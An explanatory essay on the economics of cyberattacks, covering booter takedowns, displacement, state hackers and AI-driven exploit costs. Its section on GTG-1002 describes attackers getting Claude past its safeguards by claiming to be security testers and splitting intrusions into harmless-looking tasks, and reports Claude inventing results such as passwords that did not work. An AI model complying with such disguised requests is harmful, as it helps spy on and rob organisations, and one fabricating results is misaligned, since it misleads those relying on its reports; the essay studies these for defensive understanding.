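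Allodi and colleagues cite earlier work that found mass attacks on only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws. If that still holds, a defender can gain a lot by blocking the few exploits that mass attackers use. This would help the owner of an industrial machine whose software nobody can update, but not an owner facing a group willing to develop an exploit for that particular machine. If new exploits cost nothing, the textbook model would apply again.

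### Shutting down attacks for hire

Police action against booters is a more direct test. Booters are services that knock people and websites offline, and they typically charge $10 to $20 a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to disrupt an online exam or disconnect an opponent from a game.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), measured how the number of attacks changed after police and courts acted. They used decoy computers that recorded the victims of a common type of attack, along with the totals that booters published on their own websites. From the long-term trend and the time of year, they estimated how many attacks to expect each week. They then looked for periods when the number recorded by the decoys was much lower, and found five:

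| Event before the fall | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

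Because Collier and colleagues first identified falls in the number of attacks and then looked for events that matched them, some of the matches could be coincidences. Other well-publicised court cases had no clear effect. But differences between countries support the idea that police action mattered. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the United States, Germany and Poland fell significantly, while attacks on Russian targets didn't. Attackers in Russia had less reason to fear extradition.

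Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled after the same takedown. Collier and colleagues thought this was revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation. Making one crime riskier for criminals can therefore provoke other crimes.

The FBI's 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and as the market recovered, the third ended up with about 60% of it. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that one seized booter was back among the million most popular websites within three days, using an address its operators had registered in advance. It concludes that seizing booters' websites doesn't help victims, because the machines that produce the unwanted traffic probably stay online.

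British police had more lasting success with a campaign that cost a few thousand pounds and removed the excuse of not knowing the law. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people who searched for booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been growing but stayed flat during the campaign, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. The data record the locations of victims but not of attackers, so the comparison assumes that many people attack targets in their own country. Growth in Britain resumed soon after the adverts ended. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

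Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation, in which the FBI seized about half of all working booters in December 2022 and more in May 2023. British police also set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that came back | 25 | 11 |
| Median time before they came back | 19 hours | 42 hours |
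| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell by 20–40% for at most six weeks | No clear effect |

Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the December 2022 seizures may have achieved less than the table suggests. Nine of the 11 booters seized in May had returned after the December seizures, so their operators already knew how to get back online. Some needed only an hour to buy a new web address and move the site there.

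The booters that came back after December had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than before, yet the number of attacks recovered within six weeks. Vu and colleagues think new booters may have taken over the customers, or attackers may have found other methods. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both sets of seizures. Counting only visits to the seized services would have made a temporary fall in attacks look lasting.

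Still, 23 of the 48 operators didn't return, and some offered their code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. Five years earlier, people on HackForums had mostly discussed how little British police could do, but now they had begun to write about the fear of arrest. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that it would be a win if teenagers and gamers gave up booters and only committed criminals still used them. The evidence so far shows that frequent disruption can make booters less convenient, but not that it permanently reduces attacks.

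### Warning people who have already broken in

A warning costs even less than an advert, and researchers can test it by showing it to only some intruders. Maimon, Sobesto and Cukier did this in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), using computers they had set up for people to attack. Some of the computers displayed a warning to anyone who got in. The researchers recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers in one experiment and 3,768 on 502 computers in another.

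The warning shortened intruders' visits, but it didn't make them leave at once or come back less often. Criminologists call this restrictive deterrence, meaning that people still commit the crime but limit it to reduce their chances of getting caught. The warning shortened repeat visits less on computers with fast internet connections, which are more useful to an attacker. Rational choice theory would predict this, since a larger reward justifies more risk.

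Even a short visit can give an intruder enough time to copy a file. In a later trial, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found that a banner about surveillance didn't significantly affect whether intruders entered commands or came back. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime prevention programmes, classes such banners as "Ineffective."

Warnings may work better on people who haven't yet committed themselves. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from the Dutch research institute NSCR, describes an experiment in which warning messages halved visits to a pornography website. Someone only curious about a site can easily turn back, while an intruder has already made the effort to break in. This might also explain why the British adverts seemed to work on people still searching for a booter.

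### When card fraud moved abroad and online

Criminals who find one crime blocked may switch to another target, place or method, which criminologists call displacement. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *E-crime solutions and crime displacement* warned that this might be a bigger problem with electronic crime than with violence or theft, though nobody had measured it at the time. Unlike a burglar, a hacker can switch to easier targets, even in another country, without travelling.

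British card fraud is a well-known example. Shops used to check a customer's signature, which a thief could practise. Under chip and PIN, the shop's terminal checks a chip that is hard to copy, and the customer types in a secret number. Fraud in shops fell after the change, but Böhme and Moore note that fraud rose sharply at foreign cash machines and in purchases where the seller never sees the card, such as online ones. Criminals could still copy a British card and use the copy at a foreign machine that didn't check the chip. Banks had correctly expected smaller losses from missing and stolen cards in Britain, but they hadn't expected fraudsters to change their methods so quickly.

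This doesn't mean that chip and PIN achieved nothing. To find out how much crime moved and how much disappeared, researchers have to count the crimes it might have moved to as well. They also need to estimate what would have happened without the new protection, as in this example with invented figures:

| Fraud | Before | After | Expected without chip and PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| In shops | £200 million | £80 million | £200 million |
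| At foreign cash machines | £40 million | £90 million | £40 million |
| Online | £100 million | £160 million | £150 million |
| Total | £340 million | £330 million | £390 million |

Fraud in shops fell by £120 million, while online fraud rose by £60 million, from £100 million to £160 million, and fraud at foreign cash machines rose by £50 million. The combined rise nearly matches the fall, but some of it may not be displacement. If online shopping grew by half in the same period, online fraud would have grown with it to £150 million, and only £10 million of the online increase would have come from displacement. Adding the £50 million at foreign cash machines, £60 million of the shop fraud would have moved and the remaining £60 million would have disappeared.

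The hardest figure to establish is how much crime would have happened without the change, because nobody can observe it. Researchers can estimate it by projecting the earlier trend or by looking at a place where nothing changed. Collier and colleagues did both in studying booters, using the United States as a comparison for Britain. Researchers may also miss crime that has moved somewhere they didn't look. For example, a researcher who counted only fraud within Britain would have missed the fraud that moved to foreign cash machines.

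Moving also costs criminals something. A gang that copies British cards and uses them abroad has to give a share of the money to somebody there who withdraws it. Both theories therefore predict more displacement when the alternative is almost as easy and rewarding. Customers who lose one booter can find another in minutes, which may be why attacks recovered so quickly. Many visitors to the seized booters already knew of alternatives, since about a quarter of the internet addresses that Vu and colleagues recorded had been used to visit more than one.

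### Offenders who do not weigh the costs

Many people commit crimes without calculating carefully, and some misjudge the risk. Many booter customers wrongly thought the attacks were legal, and operators whom researchers questioned in 2014 weren't worried about the police. Rational choice theory can still apply to them, because people can only respond to the risks they know about. It predicts that more arrests won't deter anyone who hasn't heard of them. This also helps explain why telling people about the law could work when several well-publicised court cases didn't.

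Habit is harder to tell apart from calculation. An attacker who keeps using an old exploit may have decided that a new one isn't worth the effort, or he may never have thought about it. If a much more profitable exploit became available cheaply, only the attacker who calculates would switch quickly. The Symantec data don't show what attackers could have earned, so they can't be used to distinguish habit from calculation. A habitual attacker might also carry on after his attacks have stopped working. One customer's software kept sending requests to a seized booter for months. If habit is common, attackers will still change their behavior in the direction the theory predicts, but they will do so late.

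Others attack to impress their friends or other hackers. Rational choice theory can treat admiration as a reward, and Allodi and colleagues allow for it in their model. If admiration is the reward, a bank that blocks stolen money does nothing to discourage someone who wants to boast about getting in. A takedown could even make a booter's operator more famous. But if researchers count whatever an offender seems to want as a reward, no behaviour could contradict the theory. They have to say in advance what the reward is and test whether removing it changes behaviour.

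Boredom can lead people into cybercrime or out of it. A bored teenager may pay for an attack because it is cheap and easy, and a small obstacle might make him do something else. People who run criminal services get bored with low-paid maintenance work, and some quit. This is a reason to expect more from measures that make crime tedious. If the police make booter operators rebuild their sites every few months, some operators may quit even if they are never arrested.

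Coercion is a more serious problem for rational choice theory. The trafficked workers in scam compounds can't respond to a lower reward or a higher risk of prison by finding another job, because their captors won't let them leave. The theory therefore doesn't explain why they commit fraud, although it may still explain what their bosses do. Longer prison sentences for the workers would punish trafficking victims without reducing scams, while taking the bosses' profits might reduce them. Routine activity theory is less affected, because it doesn't depend on why the offender is willing to act. For example, a filter that blocks a scam message protects the recipient whether or not the sender had a choice.

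## What limits state-backed attackers if profit does not?

Trafficked scam workers commit fraud whether or not it pays them, but their bosses still need the money. A government that employs hackers usually pays them to collect information, cause damage or gain political influence rather than to make money.

If each attempt to break into a country's defence ministry cost $500,000 and one in 20 succeeded, a success would cost $10 million on average. A thief would have to sell what he found for more than that to make a profit. An intelligence agency could pay for the failures out of its budget, as long as its government thought the ministry's war plans were worth $10 million.

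The budget still limits what the agency can do. Suppose it has 40 skilled hackers. Reading a foreign ministry's email would take 10 of them a year, stealing missile designs would take 25, and preparing to sabotage a power grid would take 20. If it chose the grid, it would have to pay those 20 salaries and also give up the missile designs, because too few hackers would be left to steal them. Such an agency may leave an ordinary company alone because its hackers are busy elsewhere, unless the company's network offers a way into something the government wants.

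The need for secrecy also limits state-backed attackers. As an article on Lawfare explains, victims who discover an intrusion can cancel the stolen passwords, fix the flaw and remove the harmful software. A spy who hoped to read a minister's email for years then loses access to all later messages. If the victim tells others about the flaw, the exploit may stop working everywhere. Suppose an exploit costs $2 million and each use has a 10% chance of exposing it. It will last for ten uses on average, so each use effectively costs $200,000. A government might pay that to spy on a rival's generals, but it is unlikely to pay that to spy on a shopkeeper.

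### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet was a computer worm that the United States and Israel designed to damage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Many people took it as proof that computer attacks are cheap and hard to stop. Rebecca Slayton tested this belief in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) by estimating what the attack cost both sides and what they stood to gain. She compared:

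*value of attacking − cost of attacking*, and *value of defending − cost of defending*

In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton summarised her figures, which suggest that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. But both sides seemed to value Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, so she concluded that their leaders were unlikely to have been thinking much about costs.

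Most of the money went on people and intelligence. The attackers needed to know, for example, how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so hackers can't simply copy it from a computer. Slayton notes in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017) that governments have to send human spies to get this knowledge, which is expensive and risky. Bellovin, in *The Economics of Cyberwar*, also thought that attacking a well-defended target requires excellent intelligence, and considered Stuxnet's precise targeting one of its most striking features.

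Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months, according to Slayton. If the attackers spent $300 million and delay was worth $10 billion a year to them, they gained at most $2.5 billion, about eight times what they spent. This estimate is rough because nobody knows what a delay was worth to them. Even a short delay may have been very valuable, because Israel had proposed bombing Natanz and the United States wanted to avoid that.

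Stuxnet's development budget also doesn't account for its effects on Iran or for any spending it shared with other operations. Slayton thought Stuxnet probably made Iran more determined to enrich uranium and led it to build up its own hacking forces. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* describes an Iranian attack on American banks that affected millions of customers. It also reports a claim in the documentary *Zero Days* that Stuxnet was a small part of a larger plan against Iran that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, or perhaps billions. If the same spies and hackers worked on both, it is hard to say how much of the money spent on them should be counted toward Stuxnet.

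Slayton's comparison is good evidence against the idea that attacking is always cheaper than defending. It doesn't show that high costs protect a target, since the attackers paid those costs. It also has little bearing on ordinary spying, because copying files doesn't require knowledge of equipment such as centrifuges.

Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, called Stuxnet a likely outlier and noted that Natanz was cheap to defend because it was isolated from other networks. Slayton replied that people study Chernobyl because it was important, even though it wasn't typical. She described her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, because successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. Valeriano hoped that war games could provide better data. But when Slayton asked an organiser of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful break-in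 took, he said they didn't record this and that the exercise wasn't realistic enough anyway.

### Fast, powerful or under control

Stuxnet took about five years to develop, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it after it had spread far beyond Natanz. Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that such problems are normal. Hackers who want to disrupt something have to work secretly inside systems other people designed. They want to act quickly, do a lot of damage and control the effects, but improving one of these tends to make the other two worse.

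State-backed hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, so they make more mistakes. Attacking more computers makes them more likely to get caught, and attacking more sensitive machinery requires them to learn more. They can gain control by testing carefully and attacking fewer targets, but this takes time and limits the damage. Maschmeyer called this trade-off between speed, damage and control a "subversive trilemma" because spies who infiltrate governments and factories face the same problem.

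Maschmeyer tested the idea on five attacks that researchers and governments have linked to Russia. A group called Sandworm, part of Russian military intelligence, carried out the last four:

| Target or name | Preparation | Damage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers failed for hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power | Power returned within 6 hours |
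| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power | Power returned in 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine | It spread to 65 countries |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | It stayed under control but achieved little |

Before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, Sandworm sent phishing emails to power company employees and then spent many months learning how to operate the equipment. In December its hackers disconnected about 30 substations and flooded the companies' phone lines with calls. Employees switched to manual control and restored the power. The lost electricity was only about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily consumption. The companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier and might have prevented the outage if they had acted then.

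In 2016 Sandworm used a more advanced program that might have damaged equipment and caused outages lasting days. But the hackers hadn't noticed that the control system reversed network addresses, so some of their commands never reached their targets. The power company had also learned from the first attack and switched to manual control faster.

These two attacks show how much work it takes to cause even a short blackout, but they are weaker evidence for the trade-off with speed than they appear in the table. The 31-month figure for the December 2016 attack seems to include preparation for the 2015 attack, because it goes back to May 2014, when Sandworm sent its first phishing emails. The second, more ambitious attack came only 12 months after the first blackout. Experience may therefore let a group become faster and more dangerous at the same time, although Sandworm still made a basic mistake.

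NotPetya is a better example of losing control. Sandworm broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and hid NotPetya in a software update. It then spread automatically from the customers' computers to others and destroyed their data. It displayed a ransom demand, but no key could have restored the files. Victims would soon stop paying a ransomware gang that did this, but Sandworm didn't depend on ransom payments.

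According to Maschmeyer, NotPetya reduced Ukraine's economic output in 2017 by about 0.5%. It also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The United States responded with sanctions and later charged six Russian officers. Researchers at the security company ESET thought Sandworm had underestimated how far NotPetya would spread. But Russia may have been willing to accept this damage, in which case losing control was less of a failure than Maschmeyer's account implies.

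BadRabbit used much of NotPetya's code, but it didn't spread automatically and its encryption was reversible. This suggests Sandworm had wanted more control over NotPetya than it had. BadRabbit also took longer to prepare, which may indicate that control takes time, but this evidence is weaker because work on BadRabbit began before NotPetya spread out of control.

Maschmeyer concluded that cyber operations are usually too slow, too weak or too unreliable to achieve much politically. Healey (2022) objected that this ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that hacking becomes less attractive as a government's goals become more important and urgent. His five cases can't settle this, since they come from one conflict and mostly from one group. They also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, during which Sandworm attacked the country's power grid again.

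The trilemma applies mainly to sabotage. A spy doesn't have to make anything happen in the target's systems, and may be content to copy files unnoticed for years. Maschmeyer left espionage out of his study.

### Building a force of hackers

A government can't solve these problems just by buying better software. Max Smeets, who studies military cyber forces, argued in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that a state needs people, exploits, tools and infrastructure such as servers, and an organisation that makes them work together. He considered people the most important. Hackers depend on analysts who understand the target, linguists who can read what they steal, lawyers who approve operations and administrators who keep the servers running. A country can therefore announce a cyber command long before it can carry out a serious attack.

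Smeets was more optimistic than Maschmeyer about what a capable force could achieve. In a passage Maschmeyer quotes, Smeets and Richard Harknett wrote that cyber campaigns can change the balance of power without military violence. The two views are compatible if only a few states can build a capable force.

Poor organisation can slow down even a rich state's hackers. An article in War on the Rocks argues that operations at US Cyber Command that could help in a crisis within hours take weeks or months because of the patient habits it inherited from the National Security Agency, rather than because of technology. Some of the slowness described in Maschmeyer's trilemma may therefore come from bureaucracy, which a state could reform.

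### A government that does need the money

North Korea is the main exception to the rule that states don't hack for profit. International sanctions cut it off from most legal trade, so its hackers steal money for the government. A United Nations panel investigated 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency businesses between 2017 and 2023, which brought in about $3 billion. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which 11 countries set up after Russia ended the panel's work, estimated that North Korea stole at least another $2.8 billion from January 2024 to September 2025. More than half of that came from the February 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea.

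These hackers still have to launder what they steal, but the need to profit limits them much less than it limits ordinary gangs. One theft like the one from Bybit can pay for years of failed attacks, and they don't have to fear arrest at home. Foreign currency may also be worth more to a country under sanctions than to a gang, so the government might accept laundering fees that would put a gang out of business.

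North Korean hackers' need for money makes them more predictable than other state hackers. Companies that hold a lot of cryptocurrency should expect their attention. A company that holds none is less likely to interest those who steal for revenue, but North Korea's spies may still target it. The government has also attacked for political reasons. According to the FBI, its hackers damaged Sony Pictures in 2014 over a film that mocked the country's leader.

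### A Chinese group that used Claude

AI could make skilled staff less of a limit. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group, which it named GTG-1002, using its Claude models to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

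The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The AI agents searched for weaknesses, broke in, tried stolen passwords and sorted through the data they copied. People chose the targets and decided when to break in, which passwords to use and which data to keep. In one example in the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes checking and approving its work.

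The 80% to 90% figure covers the attacks but not the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, which people did. He thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without that system. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its output.

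Outsiders can't verify most of this. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic hadn't published technical traces that defenders could look for, and said the techniques were ordinary ones that existing tools could detect. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but said outsiders didn't know how often people had to step in or which tasks AI had sped up. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) also reported doubts about the 90% figure. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests. These can show that a person wasn't typing each command, but they are less reliable for estimating how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic also sells Claude for cyber defence, so it benefits when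 people take AI attacks seriously.

If Anthropic is broadly right, the group saved on staff but made itself easier to discover. Its requests passed through the computers of Anthropic, an American company, which spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and warned victims. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers hadn't used a private model, and suggested that they wanted attention. They may also have wanted the best model available and underestimated the risk. Being discovered didn't expose many valuable exploits, because they relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools.

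State hackers have continued to use Claude since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a suspected Russia-linked spying campaign that CyberScoop says targeted more than 20 organisations. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that people now often supervise such attacks instead of carrying them out.

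Anthropic also claims that AI has removed the advantage in skill that state hackers had over lone criminals. This seems too strong as a general claim, since the company sees only attacks that use its own models, and hacking skill is only one of a state's advantages. A criminal with Claude still can't send a spy into a nuclear plant, and the police can arrest him if his country wants to stop him.

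### Which limits disappear without a profit motive

Some of the limits on thieves don't apply to spies and saboteurs at all, while others take a different form:

| For a thief | For a spy or saboteur |
|---|---|
| Attacks must earn more than they cost on average | A success must be worth the money and staff it takes away from other missions |
| Viable targets must be common enough, or easy enough to recognise | The government chooses a target because it is important, then looks for a way in |
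| The stolen access must become cash | Nobody has to cash out, but analysts must make sense of stolen files, and sabotage must work |
| Discovery can lead to arrest | Discovery can end the access, expose an exploit and provoke sanctions or retaliation |

The limits in the right-hand column depend on the government. A government that expects a war may stop worrying about sanctions, and one already under sanctions has less to lose. A misaligned AI might not worry about sanctions either, but it wouldn't automatically have a state's budget or spies.

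Defences that take away a thief's profit do little against spies and saboteurs, but those that slow an intruder down or help the victim recover are useful against all three. For example, Ukraine's election staff had backups, and its power companies could still run their substations by hand.

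## Does AI make hacking profitable where it was not?

A hacker who needs a profit leaves alone any program or person that would cost more to attack than it brings in. AI could make some of them worth his time by lowering the cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, described the value of an attack with a formula close to Herley's profit condition:

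*value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit*

An attacker's profit from an exploit is the revenue per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the exploit. The number of users affects revenue much more than it affects that cost, so hackers prefer popular programs even though these are better protected. In a hypothetical example, an exploit for a program with ten million users costs $500,000 to develop and brings in ten cents per user, or $1 million, for a profit of $500,000. A program with only 10,000 users has had less testing, so an exploit for it costs $20,000, but it brings in just $1,000 and the hacker loses $19,000. If AI could develop the same exploit for $200, the hacker would make $800.

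Carlini and colleagues therefore predicted that attackers would turn to software with few users. Much of it has simple flaws that nobody has found, because neither thieves nor honest researchers had a good reason to look. They also predicted that extortion would be tailored to each victim. A ransomware gang makes the same threat to everyone because studying each victim takes too long, but a language model could read a victim's messages and find what they would pay most to keep secret. AI could make both kinds of attack scalable by reducing the effort needed for each target.

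### Browser extensions and old emails

AI was already cheaper than people at some hacking tasks in 2024. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) put the cost of exploiting a known flaw with GPT-4 at $8.80, compared with an estimated $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. Finding unknown flaws is harder. Carlini and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for them in the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The search cost $270 and turned up 54 possible flaws. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious.

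That is $90 for each serious flaw, not counting the cost of checking the reports. If an expert paid $50 an hour spent half an hour on each report, the total would rise to $1,620, or $540 per serious flaw. Companies with millions of users pay researchers an average of $501 for reporting a flaw of this type, so a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users is probably worth much less. Carlini and colleagues concluded that the attack was not yet profitable, but might be if models of the same ability became much cheaper.

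To test personal extortion, Carlini and colleagues used about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. An older search tool cost $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords, of which almost 70% were real. A language model cost between $60 and $100 and found over 600, of which more than 95% were real. They calculated that the language model was the better choice for a thief if a password was worth more than $0.40, or a card number more than $4.48. Sellers in the chat channels of 2008 asked more than that for email passwords and for some card numbers, so the extra cost could have been worthwhile if buyers paid those prices. But people now send far fewer passwords by email than Enron's employees did, and the calculation assumes that sorting real passwords from false ones is free.

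Finding secrets that a keyword search would miss was more expensive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague. Only this model could do so reliably, and running it on all 150 employees' emails would have cost several thousand dollars. An extortionist who found only this affair would need the employee to pay at least that much to break even, and he might refuse.

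The researchers also had a model search a million images from the internet, at about one cent each. It found 12 that contained sensitive financial information. Because such images were so rare, each one cost more than $800 to find, on average.

In another test, an AI agent filled in the forms for a $500 transfer on a bank's website, using about $3 worth of computing. The real bank would have asked the customer to confirm a payment to a new recipient, and a thief would have needed an account to receive it. AI made stolen access cheaper to use but didn't remove these obstacles to cashing out.

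### One search of 2,849 contracts

Whether an attack is profitable is easier to measure when the target itself holds the money, as smart contracts do. These programs hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Their balances are public, and a researcher can copy the blockchain onto a private computer and test how much an exploit would steal. Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to build SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that thieves had robbed. They also searched 2,849 contracts with no known flaws for new ones.

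GPT-5 examined all 2,849 for $3,476, or $1.22 each. It found two flaws worth a total of $3,694 in the simulation, for a profit of $218. One flaw, worth about $2,500, let anyone increase their own balance of a token. The other let anyone claim fees that belonged to someone else.

The numbers fit Herley's condition for attacking everyone, under which the density of viable targets must exceed *C / (G + C)*. Here *C* is the $1.22 that the thief loses on a contract with no usable flaw. An average flaw brought in $1,847, so the net gain *G* is $1,847 minus $1.22:

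*density = 2 / 2,849 = 0.00070*

*threshold = 1.22 / 1,847 = 0.00066*

The density is only just above the threshold. If GPT-5 had missed the fee flaw, the search would have lost almost $1,000, and if it had missed the more valuable one, over $2,000. Luck could easily have decided whether the search made a profit. If searches of similar contracts found two flaws on average, about 41% of them would find one or none.

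In this search, 2,847 of 2,849 attempts brought in nothing, and they accounted for nearly the whole cost. Carlini and colleagues had argued that AI's mistakes hardly matter to a thief, because if 10% of his attempts fail, he loses only 10% of the value. Their argument holds if most attempts succeed.

#### What the filters were worth

The search came close to breaking even only because Xiao and colleagues had already discarded most contracts with simple filters. The last column of the table shows what it would have cost to examine all the remaining contracts with GPT-5 at each stage:

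| Contracts | Number | Cost at $1.22 each |
|---|---|---|
| All those set up on one blockchain in six months | 9,437,874 | $11.5 million |
| Those that follow a common standard for tokens | 73,542 | $89,700 |
| Those with a trade in September 2025 | 39,000 | $47,600 |
| Those with published source code | 23,500 | $28,700 |
| Those with at least $1,000 available on exchanges | 2,849 | $3,476 |

The last filter alone saved about $25,200 by removing 20,651 contracts. If flaws were as common in those contracts as in the rest, they would have contained 14 or 15. Each flaw would have brought in less than $1,000, or at most $14,500 in total, so examining the contracts would have lost more than $10,000.

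These filters screened out targets unlikely to be worth attacking, as the absurd story in a Nigerian scam email does. They cost almost nothing because anyone can look up how much money a smart contract holds. A thief can't see from outside how much he could collect from a company or individual, so the same AI could make money attacking smart contracts and lose money attacking companies or individuals.

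The filters also discarded some viable targets. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 thefts from smart contracts, and about a fifth of the contracts had no published source code. A thief using Xiao and colleagues' method would have skipped those contracts.

#### Could a thief have kept the $218?

The $218 profit would probably have disappeared outside the simulation. If a launderer had charged more than 6% of the $3,694, or an exchange had frozen that much, the thief would have lost money. He would also have had to set up the search, and $218 pays for just over four hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour. The simulation gave the AI agent a million units of the blockchain's own currency to trade with, whereas a real thief would have to own or borrow whatever his exploit required.

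The attacker would also have had rivals. Four days after GPT-5 found the fee flaw, a real thief used it to take about $1,000. A volunteer rescued the money exposed by the other flaw before anyone could steal it. If one equally fast rival had reached half the flaws first, the attacker would have spent the same $3,476 on the search but made only $1,847 on average, losing about $1,600.

However, the cost of using AI is falling quickly. The amount of text Claude models had to process for a successful exploit fell by about two thirds in under six months. If the cost of every attempt fell as much, the search would cost about $1,160, and the revenue from one average flaw would cover it. But the drop was measured only for successful attempts, and most of the money in the search was spent on failed ones.

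### Larger sums from newer models

Models took much larger amounts in later tests. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release partly because of its skill at hacking. They used 12 contracts from thefts that became known after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have learned about the thefts in training. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each and took $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next best model. Cheng and colleagues estimated that the revenue of Anthropic's models on these contracts had recently been doubling every 0.7 months.

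In June 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that an agent using GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million from 200 contracts, with computing costs of $2.39 per contract, or $478 in total.

These tests leave out most of the cost of a real attack, because somebody had already picked out contracts that thieves were able to rob. Huang and colleagues also told the agent what type of flaw each contract had and where to find it. A thief without this help would first have to look for the flaws. If they were as common as in the SCONE-bench search, he would have to examine about 285,000 contracts to come across 200 flaws, which would cost $680,000 at $2.39 per contract. He would still make a profit if he could find and exploit them as well as the agent did. But the flaws in the SCONE-bench search were worth less than $2,000 on average, and flaws worth hundreds of thousands of dollars are probably much rarer. If they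 were more than 84 times rarer than the flaws in that search, he would lose money.

The totals also depend on a few huge thefts. In Huang and colleagues' collection, the median thief made $49,000, but the average was $2.1 million, and the largest theft accounted for nearly half of the total. Two of the 19 flaws that AI exploited in the 2025 part of SCONE-bench supplied 92% of the revenue. A model that exploits one more contract can therefore steal several times as much without being several times more skilled. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money a contract held, not on how complicated it was. The time it takes for the stolen total to double is thus a poor measure of how fast the models' skill is improving, although a thief would care more about the money.

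The tests measure what AI could steal, but they don't show how much criminals have earned with it. A theft from a smart contract may look the same on the blockchain whether a person or an AI agent found the flaw. Figures for whole industries are also inconclusive. Ransomware attacks increased in 2025, which could be because AI made them cheaper or because the price of access to company networks fell.

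### Thieves, bounty hunters and owners

Anyone who can afford to search for flaws in order to steal can also afford to search in order to fix them. The two may not get the same reward, however. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compared a thief with an honest researcher who earns a bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw. In their model, both use the same AI and pay a cost *c* to examine a contract. A share *ρ* of contracts has a flaw worth *V*, and each of the two has an even chance of finding it first. The thief takes everything, while the researcher receives a share *b*:

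*thief's expected profit = ρV/2 − c*

*researcher's expected profit = bρV/2 − c*

The thief breaks even when *V* equals *2c/ρ*, and the researcher when it equals *2c/(bρ)*. With a cost of $3 per contract and a bounty of 10%, the flaws have to be worth at least this much:

| Contracts with a flaw | Thief breaks even | Researcher breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $60,000 | $600,000 |
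| 1 in 100,000 | $600,000 | $6 million |

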